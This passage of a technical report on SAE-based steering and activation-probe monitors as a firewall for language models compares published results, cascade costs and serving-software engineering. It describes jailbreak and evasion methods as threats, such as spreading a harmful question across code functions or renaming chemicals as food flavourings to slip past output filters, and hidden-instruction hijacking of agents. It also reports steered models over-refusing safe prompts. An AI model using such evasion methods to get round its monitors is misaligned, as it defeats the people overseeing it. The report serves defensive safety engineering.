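3. It keeps features whose median difference is reliably above or below zero in a statistical test, and ranks them by the size of that median divided by the standard deviation.
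4. During use, it adds each selected feature's average difference, multiplied by a strength α, to move the activation back towards the plain request.

In Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 features were weaker in the jailbreaks, and 19 were inactive. Assogba and colleagues infer that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that a plain harmful request would activate. If so, the method restores signals that the model's safety training relies on, and it can't help much with requests the model would answer even without a jailbreak.

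In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026), the starting point is how often each feature is active in two sets of texts. If a feature is active on a share p of one set and q of the other, the distance between them is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A feature that is active on 80% of one set and 20% of the other has a distance of 0.28 bits, and one that is equally common in both has a distance of zero. The method adds up these distances over all features. It then uses the SAE's own weights to estimate how a push along each direction would change every feature's rate of activity, and it selects the pushes that bring the total closest to the target. A feature can therefore rank highly even if it is about equally common in both sets, because pushing it affects others.

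These methods find effective features, but people often can't tell why the features work. The top CC-Delta feature on Llama is labeled as being about free speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but the labels of the next few are about web links, music artists and health drinks. Of the ten most influential features in Morise's safety experiment, four were active on dangerous content or on phrases of agreement and refusal. The other six were active mainly on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Reviewers can check a detector by reading its features, but they learn much less from reading the features of a steering rule chosen this way.

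### Layer, tokens and strength

Most of these methods edit the residual stream in the middle of the model. Assogba and colleagues used layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. The Sparse Representation Steering experiments used layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and steering was most effective and stable in the middle layers. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini because their SAE had a much lower training loss there, though a low training loss is little evidence that an SAE will steer well. Assogba and colleagues tested 13 SAEs at the same layer and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality reliably predicted how well an SAE steered.

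Engineers also choose which tokens to edit. Cho and colleagues start at the last token of the prompt, so the model reads most of the prompt unaltered. Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token, including the special token that begins the text, while Assogba and colleagues leave special tokens alone because SAEs handle them badly. Edits probably have to continue on the tokens that follow the first edited one. Morise shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations on a single token and found that the effect spread through the later layers for that token, but little of it seemed to carry over to the next token.

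The right strength depends on the model, the layer and the SAE. O'Brien and colleagues clamped features to 10 or 12 in Phi-3 Mini but to 2.5 in Llama, and Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 in Gemma. Such numbers can't be carried from one system to another. The results of a strength sweep are more informative. Cho and colleagues varied the strength of refusal steering in Gemma-2-2B and measured refusals of harmful requests in HarmBench, refusals of safe but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

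| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5× | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1× | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5× | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2× | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

When steered beyond the standard strength, the model refused more safe requests but no more harmful ones. At twice the standard strength, its output collapsed and it refused almost nothing. An operator who increased the strength in an emergency could end up with fewer refusals than without steering. MMLU scores barely changed, so a team monitoring only that exam would have missed the extra refusals and most of the collapse.

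### What stronger refusals cost Phi-3 Mini

The most influential measurement of steering's drawbacks comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They clamped feature 22373 on all inputs, harmful or not, and compared the steered model with the unsteered model and with a model told to consider safety in its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Their tests used WildGuard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes jailbreaks; Crescendo, an attack that works up to a harmful request over several turns; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

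| | Unsteered | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
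| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made Phi-3 Mini safer, although the model had already received extensive safety training. But even at the lower clamp value of 10, it refused two-fifths of safe WildGuard prompts, and its scores fell by about 10 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Raising the clamp to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by another 5 points but lowered the score on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%, by another 23 points.

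The steered model scored lower because it gave worse answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. Reconstruction error did not cause them either, because the researchers added it back.

Strengthening a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, could lower benchmark scores even more than strengthening the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering for refusal also lowered scores in Llama-3.1-8B, where a clamp at 2.5 reduced MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%. The clamp raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% and refusals of safe ones from 3.1% to 11.9%. These results suggest that the damage comes from forcing a feature to a high value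 on every token, whatever the feature is for.

The Phi-3 experiments don't establish that every form of SAE steering has this side effect, because they used one small SAE in an early layer and changed one feature at a time. Assogba and colleagues argue that earlier work steered too few features and trusted the features' descriptions too much. The first criticism applies to O'Brien and colleagues, but the second doesn't, because they chose their feature by trial.

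### Whether newer methods cost less

Newer methods generally spread the change over more features. Their published costs are lower, though each study measured something different:

| Method | Safety | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Delta, four models | Safety score up 6.5 to 17.1 points | Instruction-following down 6.8 to 9.4 points, MMLU down 0.6 to 2.6 |
| CorrSteer, Gemma-2-2B, standard strength | Refusals of harmful requests up from 46.4% to 60.4% | Refusals of safe requests up from 2.4% to 21.9%, MMLU down 0.2 points |
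| Sparse Representation Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Refusals of harmful requests up from 94% to 100% | Grammar errors per 100 tokens up from 0.78 to 0.95 |
| Morise's first-order method | Harmlessness up by at most 0.4 on a five-point scale | No drop in fluency |

CC-Delta has the broadest test, covering four chat models and thirteen attacks. Assogba and colleagues, who presented it at an ICML workshop in 2026, selected features using five attacks that wrap a harmful request in a fixed template. They then tested on those five, one further template, six attacks that rewrite the request, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt based on the target's answers. The table's figures exclude PAIR and come from settings in which no measure of usefulness drops by more than 10 points.

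Under that limit, general knowledge scores hardly fell, a clear improvement on the Phi-3 result. Most of the loss was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required format. That loss may be hard to avoid, because a jailbreak is itself a set of instructions. Without the limit, safety scores rose to about 99, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20% of the maximum, so the model was safe mainly because it no longer wrote readable text.

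CorrSteer's results vary a great deal between runs. With one feature per layer, refusals on HarmBench averaged 73.8% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, on a set of only 108 requests. Excessive refusals increased ninefold at the standard setting in the strength sweep, although Cho and colleagues write that they remain low. When they steered with features selected to improve mathematics, GSM8K accuracy fell from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. They attribute the drop to applying the same adjustment throughout, since different steps in a calculation may need different adjustments. Discarding features that failed the steering test brought accuracy back to 53.1%, slightly below the unsteered model.

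Sparse Representation Steering strengthens features that were active only on examples of the desired behaviour and zeroes those active only on examples of the opposite behaviour. Its safety test left little room for improvement, because Gemma already refused 94% of the 200 harmful requests without steering. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between the raw activations of two sets of examples, raised this to 99%, and the SAE method refused only two more requests than CAA. Its advantage in text quality is more convincing, since CAA raised grammar errors to 1.18 per 100 tokens. However, grammar, readability and word variety do not measure whether the model still gets answers right.

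The same gap affects Morise's safety test, in which a language model scored responses to jailbreak prompts. The best method scored 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, but everything in the comparison, including the unsteered model, scored at least 4.47, so there was little harm to remove. Fluency was the only measure of quality. Most of the paper is about steering a model to ask particular kinds of questions, such as those about causes or evidence.

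### The dispute over simpler baselines

Steering should be judged against giving the model a written instruction, which takes almost no work. *AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues found that prompting was by far the best method and that SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

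Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied at the EMNLP conference in 2025 that SAEs work well for steering if you select the right features. They ranked features by an output score, which reflects how changing a feature affects the model's next-token probabilities, rather than by the texts that activate it.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen also blamed feature selection but found a different remedy. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They filtered these features by output score, kept the 50 best and chose a separate strength for each. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so most of the improvement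 seems to have come from matching features to tags more accurately.

Prompting still scored higher overall, although the paper's title says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Steering had almost caught up on including the concept, so the rest of the gap is presumably in fluency and in following the instruction. The comparison also favours the SAE, because the researchers kept the concepts for which it had the best features. A safety team can't choose its concepts that way, because it needs good features for the specific topics it has to steer away from, such as nerve agents. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in production than in research.

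Morise reports a better result for steering compared with prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, steering produced the intended kind of question more often than a written instruction did for five of the seven kinds. But the score for steering was the best from a search over many strengths and settings, and the instructions don't appear to have been tuned in a comparable way. For one kind of question, the instruction worked only 26% of the time, which suggests that a better instruction was possible.

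Assogba and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for safety. The table gives safety scores under twelve attacks, with the same 10-point limit for CC-Delta and CAA. The reminder is a written instruction to behave responsibly, and the text filter is OpenAI's moderation service applied to the prompt.

| Model | Unprotected | CC-Delta | CAA | Reminder | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
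| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta scored higher than CAA on every model, though only barely on Gemma-2-9B. Assogba and colleagues prove that CC-Delta, with its settings fixed, adds one precomputed vector to the activation, as CAA does, so the advantage must come from how the SAE helps to choose that vector. When they removed both the comparison of shared words and the statistical selection, the method's usefulness collapsed. Comparing shared words did not help CAA.

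The reminder beat CC-Delta on Llama and came within 7 points of it on the other models, with almost no loss of usefulness. The text filter beat CC-Delta on every model without changing the model's computation, although these safety scores don't account for any harmless prompts the filter would block. Latent adversarial training, a fine-tuning method, also beat CC-Delta on Qwen, with a safety score of 79.5 and an average loss of only 1.7 points across the three measures of usefulness, but it used about twice as much training data.

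The strongest evidence for CC-Delta comes from PAIR, an attack that adapts to the model. PAIR reduced the unprotected models' safety scores to 17–22, and filtering the prompts raised them only to 36–39. CC-Delta could raise them considerably further with stronger steering, but the models became less useful as the steering increased. Steering can still work on a request disguised well enough to pass a text filter, because it acts while the model processes the request. The evidence supports SAE steering as a second layer against determined attackers more than as a replacement for a filter or a careful system prompt.

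### When other features take over

Removing a feature often changes the model's output less than the feature's label suggests, because other features carry much of the same information. One cause is feature splitting. For example, a request about rifles may activate separate features for weapons in general, firearms and military equipment.

Removing one feature can leave much of its signal in place if another active feature has a similar direction. Suppose two active features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), each with strength 1, so together they contribute (1.8, 0.6) to the activation. Removing the first leaves (0.8, 0.6). A later part of the model that reads along the first direction still receives 0.8, or 44% of the original 1.8. A dashboard that tracks the removed feature's strength would show zero, which would wrongly suggest that the signal is gone.

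Later layers can restore information that an edit removed. They add their own results to the residual stream, and their attention can bring back information from unedited earlier tokens. Editing one layer therefore does not guarantee that the change will persist in later layers.

Several findings fit this picture, although none tests it directly. O'Brien and colleagues found five separate features that increase refusals in Phi-3 Mini. Assogba and colleagues often needed tens to hundreds of features for a strong defence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen damaged Qwen's recipes only when they suppressed three features together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best possible steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a trained probe steer about equally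 well, and the study recommends adding these split features to the selection.

Redundancy makes suppression harder than amplification. A strong push on one refusal feature can change the output even if the others don't change, whereas a dangerous topic may still appear in the output as long as any of its features remains. Cho and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Strengthening features associated with success improved performance on most tasks, but subtracting features associated with failure, one in each layer, cut accuracy on one test of social bias from 75.4% to 12.2%. They explain that many of those features were inactive on successful answers, so subtracting them only added noise, though redundancy may also have contributed.

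A team that wants to suppress a topic has to judge the result by what the model writes in response to requests phrased in many ways. If the topic still appears, the team can look for features that are active in those responses and suppress them too. Each added feature increases the total change to the model's activations, and with it the risk of affecting unrelated text.

### Steering everything or only what a monitor flags

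Always-on steering exposes every user to its side effects in order to change the answers to a few harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags the prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2026), another Apple paper, also separates the decision about when to steer from the method of steering, on the grounds that uniform steering makes a model worse where it isn't needed.

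The Phi-3 figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose that a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate decides which WildGuard prompts to steer, and that flagged prompts respond to a clamp at 10 as the average prompt did. The model would then refuse 87.4% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90.7% if every prompt were steered. Refusals of safe prompts would fall from 40.6% to 6.4%, close to the unsteered rate of 6.0%. The actual rate for safe prompts would probably be a little higher than 6.4%, because harmless prompts that a monitor wrongly flags tend to be ones that the model is also more likely to treat as dangerous.

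The system could instead block every prompt the monitor flags. Under the same assumptions, this would raise refusals to 95.8% of unsafe prompts and 7.0% of safe ones. Steering would refuse about 6 fewer of every thousand safe prompts than blocking, but it would let through 84 more of every thousand unsafe ones. If the aim is a refusal, blocking is the better use of a good monitor.

Steering on demand makes more sense where a refusal would be the wrong response. O'Brien and colleagues propose it for prompts the classifier is uncertain about. For example, a nurse's question about a fatal dose might deserve a careful answer, and mild steering towards caution could be better than blocking the question. The main safety results for Phi-3 Mini, CorrSteer and Sparse Representation Steering are counts of refusals, so they don't show that steering can reliably produce such an answer.

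An operator also has to control who can set the steering direction and strength, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can use the same methods to weaken its safety training.

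## Assembling the firewall and paying for it

A firewall combines a monitor with rules for passing, holding, reviewing, blocking or steering a response before the user receives it. The monitor could use SAE features, but the two closest working systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and the monitors Goodfire offers on the hosting platform Baseten, use activation probes. Their builders' lessons about delays, thresholds and costs mostly apply to an SAE monitor too, because computing one ReLU feature takes the same arithmetic as running one probe.

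### One request from prompt to reply

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A score above 2 sends the conversation to a second model, and a score above 5 blocks it at once.

The model processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill, and the monitor scores every prompt token. The highest score is 1.2, so the model starts the decode phase, in which it writes one token at a time. The monitor scores each new token, while the service holds the latest 20 in a buffer and releases the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

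At token 140, the reply names the gas that two of the products give off, and the score rises to 2.6. The service stops releasing text and sends the conversation to the second model. The main model can keep writing in the meantime because the service holds back the new text. Half a second later, the second model classifies the reply as ordinary safety advice, and the service releases the held text. The user notices a short pause at most. If the second model had also flagged the reply, the service would have discarded the held text and ended the reply with a refusal.

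A monitor needs the prompt to judge the reply. Anthropic's earlier filter used one classifier for prompts and another that checked only replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this filter. Attackers could scatter a harmful question across the functions of a computer program so that the prompt looked harmless, or tell the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings so that the reply looked harmless.

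Anthropic then tested a single classifier that reads the whole exchange. Paid attackers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in it in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. A vulnerability was high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The new rate is less than half the old one, although two is a small number to base a rate on. A monitor that reads the answering model's activations already has context from the prompt, because attention carries information from the prompt into every later token, whereas a sidecar model has to process the prompt itself.

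### Text that has already gone out

Most chat services stream their replies, showing each piece of text as the model writes it. The service can't take back a token it has sent. The company's own app could delete a message from the screen, but the user may have copied it, and a program that received the text through an API still has it. The buffer is therefore the only protection against whatever the model writes between the start of the harm and the alarm.

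A buffer delays the start of a reply, and the text then arrives at normal speed. At 50 tokens a second, holding 20 tokens delays the first word by 0.4 seconds, while holding a complete 500-token reply delays it by ten seconds.

The buffer has to be at least as long as the monitor's reaction time, and smoothing makes a monitor slower. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores so that one odd token can't stop a reply. In use, the probe keeps a running average:

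s_t = (1 − β) · s_{t−1} + β · z_t

Here z_t is the raw score on token t, and β sets how much the newest token counts. The service stores only one number per conversation, whereas an average over a fixed window would require storing every score in the window.

If β is 2/17, a conventional match for the 16-token window that Anthropic used in training, and the alarm threshold is zero, a single spike of +20 won't set off the alarm in a conversation whose average is −4, because the average rises only to about −1.2. If the text turns harmful and every raw score jumps to +4, the average crosses zero on the sixth harmful token. A six-token buffer would hold back all six, while a three-token buffer would release the first three. Harm that becomes clear only over several sentences requires a much longer buffer, or a rule that holds the entire reply once the prompt looks suspicious.

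Agents, which are models that act through software tools, make this easier in one respect. A command or payment has no effect until the surrounding software carries it out, so the firewall can hold the complete request and score it first. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of such a check. Its probe reads the activation on the last token of the prompt and estimates whether the agent's next action will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output.

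### When the alarm is false

*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that a probe for high-stakes conversations flagged the sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit". Every monitor produces false positives like this, and how much they matter depends on what the firewall does after a flag.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Log the conversation | Storage, and a loss of privacy if staff read it |
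| Send it to a second model | The price of one more model call, and a pause |
| Send it to a person | Several minutes of staff time, and a wait too long for live chat |
| Block the reply | The user loses a legitimate answer |
| Steer the reply | The user gets an altered and possibly worse answer, usually without knowing |

It makes sense to log at a low score, call the second model at a higher one and block only at a very high one. The threshold for steering is harder to choose because steering isn't clearly milder than blocking. A blocked user knows that something happened and can rephrase or complain, while a steered user may simply get a wrong answer, given the side effects measured on Phi-3 Mini and other models.

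Steering partway through a reply also wastes computation. The unsteered model generated the tokens in the buffer, so the service has to discard them and regenerate them with the edit in place. The new text has to continue sensibly from everything before the buffer, because the user has already read it.

### Anthropic's cascade

The first version of Anthropic's filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training data from a constitution, which in this case is a set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

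The classifier that reads whole exchanges was more robust, but it used 50% more compute than the filter it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this with a cascade of two language models. A small model checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a model three times its size. If a check by the larger model takes 1 unit of compute, the average exchange takes 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 units. The small model accounts for 77% of that because it runs on every exchange.

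They then replaced the small model with a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the reply. The probe uses almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so average compute falls from 0.43 units to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold saving in the paper.

Cunningham and colleagues put the final system's overhead at 3.5% of the previous filter's cost. If the previous filter added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add a little under 1%. This conversion is rough because both the classifiers and the model they guard have changed since.

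For an escalated exchange, the final score combines both stages:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

A toxicology student's question might score 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier, for a combined score of 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the reply would go through. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than the probe or the classifier did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did, so it would have been a poor filter on its own.

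Training a probe for streaming takes some care, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. Two conversations may open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout that shared opening. The Anthropic team instead weighted each token's contribution to the loss by

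w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_u / τ)

where z̄_t is the average score over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions u in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In an exchange with just two positions, scored −3 and 2, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless almost without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets nearly all the weight, which suits a filter where one alarm stops everything that follows. Nothing in this loss depends on raw activations, so a team could train an SAE probe the same way.

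In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.073% for the previous filter and 0.036% for the cascade of two language models. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. No attacker found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions.

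Other companies have arrived at similar designs. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini check only prompts and read one middle layer, whereas Anthropic's read every layer, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a longer chain for the company's internal traffic, with activation probes followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation before people respond.

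### Goodfire's monitors and an SAE demo

Baseten runs AI models for other businesses, and in October 2026 Goodfire introduced monitors for models that it hosts. These monitors are activation probes too, even though Goodfire built its best-known deployment, the Rakuten detector, on SAE features. The reported figures are that they catch 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flag 5.5% of harmless ones, at a cost of about $185 per million exchanges and less than 2% added latency. (The 5.5% only happens to match Anthropic's figure, which is the share of all traffic that its probe escalates.)

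GuardianRail, a demonstration project from May 2026, is much closer to the SAE firewall that this kind of work aims for. It guards a customer-service agent running on Gemma 3 12B and reads features from Gemma Scope 2 while the agent works. Before the agent acts, the firewall compares safety-related features with their thresholds, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. It records the evidence for each decision and can also clamp or boost features.

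In the demo, the firewall allows an ordinary support request, blocks an attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions, and sends a case of social engineering to human review. Three chosen cases can't establish its recall or false-positive rate. The demo does show that one developer team could connect public SAEs, a serving machine and an audit log without a frontier lab's resources. It is still unknown whether the features detect attacks better than a probe on the same model would.

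### A million exchanges

Goodfire's figures imply that nearly all alarms would be false if the traffic were almost entirely harmless. If 100 of a million exchanges are malicious, and each exchange behaves like one of the tested sessions, the monitor catches 93 of them. It also flags 5.5% of the other 999,900, or about 55,000, so only about one alarm in 590 is correct. An operator that blocked every flagged exchange would refuse more than one in twenty harmless requests.

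Running the monitor costs $185, or about $2 for each malicious exchange it catches. Most of the expense comes from reviewing its alarms, which would take about 4,600 hours and cost $138,000 if a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm and earned $30 an hour.

A second model changes this. Assume that it costs one cent per check, confirms 95% of the malicious exchanges it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

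| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 93 | 54,995 |
| Confirmed by the second model | 88 | 550 |

About one alarm in seven is now correct. The second model's checks cost $551, and reviewing the 638 remaining cases takes 53 hours, or about $1,600. Including the probe, the total is around $2,300. Sending all one million exchanges straight to the second model would cost $10,000 and, at the same error rates, leave about 10,000 false alarms to review.

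The weakest assumption is that the second model wrongly confirms only 1% of the harmless exchanges it receives. The probe passes on those that most resemble attacks, which will probably be harder for the second model to classify than ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of them, about 5,500 false alarms would remain and only one alarm in 63 would be correct. Anthropic's results suggest that a low rate is possible. Its system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so the later stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. But that system is designed to detect a narrower kind of harm, and questions about hacking can be very hard to tell from legitimate security work.

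Later stages of a cascade like this can't recover malicious exchanges that earlier stages miss. The seven that the probe missed never reach the second model, which misses about five more. The usual remedy is to lower the probe's threshold, since its false alarms are now cheap to check. Doubling the share of traffic it flags would add only about $550 for the second model, plus the cost of reviewing any extra false alarms that get through.

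*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tried a different rule, sending the cases where the probe is least certain to a second model and averaging the two models' predictions. The second model can then catch some cases that the probe scored just below the threshold. The combination beat either monitor alone across a range of computing budgets, even when the second model was small and did worse than the probe. However, the study defined uncertainty as closeness to the median score. In live traffic, a message with the median score is ordinary and harmless, so a firewall would have to measure closeness to its alarm threshold instead.

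### The cost of computing features

A language model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations. By the same reasoning, an SAE encoder with m features needs about 2mn operations to process an activation of n numbers. With 32,768 features and 4,096 numbers, that is about 0.27 billion.

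| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of an 8-billion-parameter model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe on one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| 32 chosen ReLU features | 0.26 million | 0.002% |
| All 32,768 features | 0.27 billion | 1.7% |
| A million features | 8.2 billion | 51% |
| A separate guardrail model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 50% |

Computing a few chosen ReLU or JumpReLU features takes almost no compute however large the dictionary is, since the firewall needs only their encoder rows. TopK keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so the firewall has to score the whole dictionary on every token. An engineer could replace the ranking with a fixed cutoff estimated from stored text, but the features would then be active on somewhat different tokens, and the team would have to set the thresholds again.

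Reading more layers multiplies the computation a full dictionary requires. Anthropic's probe did best when it read every layer, with an attack success rate of about 1.4% on stored attacks. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs only about 377,000 operations per token. Covering the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 features each would take 8.6 billion operations per token, more than half of what the model itself uses, and would require training 32 SAEs.

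An SAE's memory use can matter more than its arithmetic. During decode, a chip spends much of its time fetching weights, and the SAE's encoder adds more weights to fetch. At two bytes per weight, the encoder with 32,768 features takes up 0.27 gigabytes and one with a million features takes up 8.2 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the model. The memory an encoder takes up could otherwise hold more users' conversations.

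Steering one feature takes about as much compute as running one or two linear probes. With a sidecar, most of the added compute comes from running the sidecar's own layers, and the SAE adds little. An 8-billion-parameter sidecar adds about 11% to the arithmetic of a 70-billion-parameter model, and it would double the arithmetic of a model its own size. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also warns about the compute needed to monitor all traffic with a comparably capable language model.

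### Inside the serving software

These estimates assume that the monitor can read the model's activations, which ordinary serving software doesn't allow. Companies run models on programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which are faster partly because they leave out the access that researchers rely on. Ko and colleagues wrote a plug-in, vLLM Hook, because standard vLLM doesn't let users read or change a deployed model's internal states. A configuration file specifies which layers to capture or steer. The first full version, described in November 2026, includes working examples of activation probes and steering vectors.

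One obstacle is CUDA graphs, a technique for speeding up inference in which the software records a fixed sequence of GPU instructions and replays it for every token. Researchers usually read activations by running extra code between layers, but the replay skips that code. Version 1 of vLLM Hook includes the code for capturing activations and steering in the recording. Ko and colleagues describe the resulting slowdown as small and advise developers to read as few internal states as possible.

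Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes the same problem on a far larger model. The company modified SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, so that it could train an SAE. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten of these machines could collect 3 billion activations in six hours. The engineers left out support for CUDA graphs because they needed only prefill, where the graphs help less. A live firewall needs that support because it also has to score the tokens that the model generates.

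A live monitor is simpler than Goodfire's system in another respect. It can compute its score on the GPU and send out one number, unless someone wants to keep the activations for a later audit. Much of the engineering in Goodfire's system went into moving activations off the GPUs without slowing the model. Even after compression, the activations filled 33 terabytes, or about 11 kilobytes per token.

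#### Many users in one batch

A serving program processes many conversations at once and joins their tokens into a single list. It also cuts long prompts into pieces and processes the pieces at different times. The firewall therefore has to record which conversation and position every token came from. A mistake in this record could block one customer because of what another wrote.

Steering adds a further complication, because users in the same batch may need different edits. One way is to give every token its own strength and direction:

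x′ = x + α_r · d_r

where r is the conversation that the token belongs to. Unflagged conversations get α_r = 0. The program performs the same addition for everyone, which fits a fixed recording better than a rule that runs only for flagged users. vLLM Hook supports this kind of use by letting each request override the steering method, strength, layers and vector in the configuration file.

#### Cached context

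The model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as keys and values, in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Many services also share this cache between requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions.

When the program takes a passage from the cache, the model doesn't recompute the passage's activations, so the monitor has none to read. The service can store the monitor's scores with the cached passage, but it must recompute them whenever the monitor changes.

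Steering also affects the cache, because the edit changes the activations in later layers and the keys and values computed from them. If the program reuses a steered passage for another user, that user's reply is partly steered too. The cache has to keep passages with different steering settings apart, so fewer requests can share them. Starting the edit at the last token of the prompt, as Cho and colleagues did, leaves nearly all of the prompt's cache unchanged.

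*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that adds a steering vector during the normal forward pass, so the model can keep using its cache during generation and needs no additional passes. The system computes the vector from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, without an SAE, but it could use an SAE feature's direction instead.

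#### Models split over many chips

Large models don't fit on one chip. A common solution is tensor parallelism, in which each chip holds a slice of every layer and computes part of the result, and the chips then add their parts together. A monitor that reads from one chip before this addition gets only a partial result. Goodfire reads the residual stream just after the addition, when the complete vector is available without further gathering.

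Steering in the wrong place visibly damages the output. If each of eight chips adds αd to its partial result before the chips combine their results, the model receives 8αd instead of αd. In the strength sweep on Gemma-2-2B, doubling the standard strength was enough to make the output collapse.

None of these problems has made SAE steering impossible. Goodfire used its modified server to steer Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in real time, turning SAE features up or down while the model wrote out its reasoning. This is good evidence that SAE steering can run on a model of that size, but Goodfire presented it as a demonstration and gave no figures for safety or answer quality.

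### Customers who see only text

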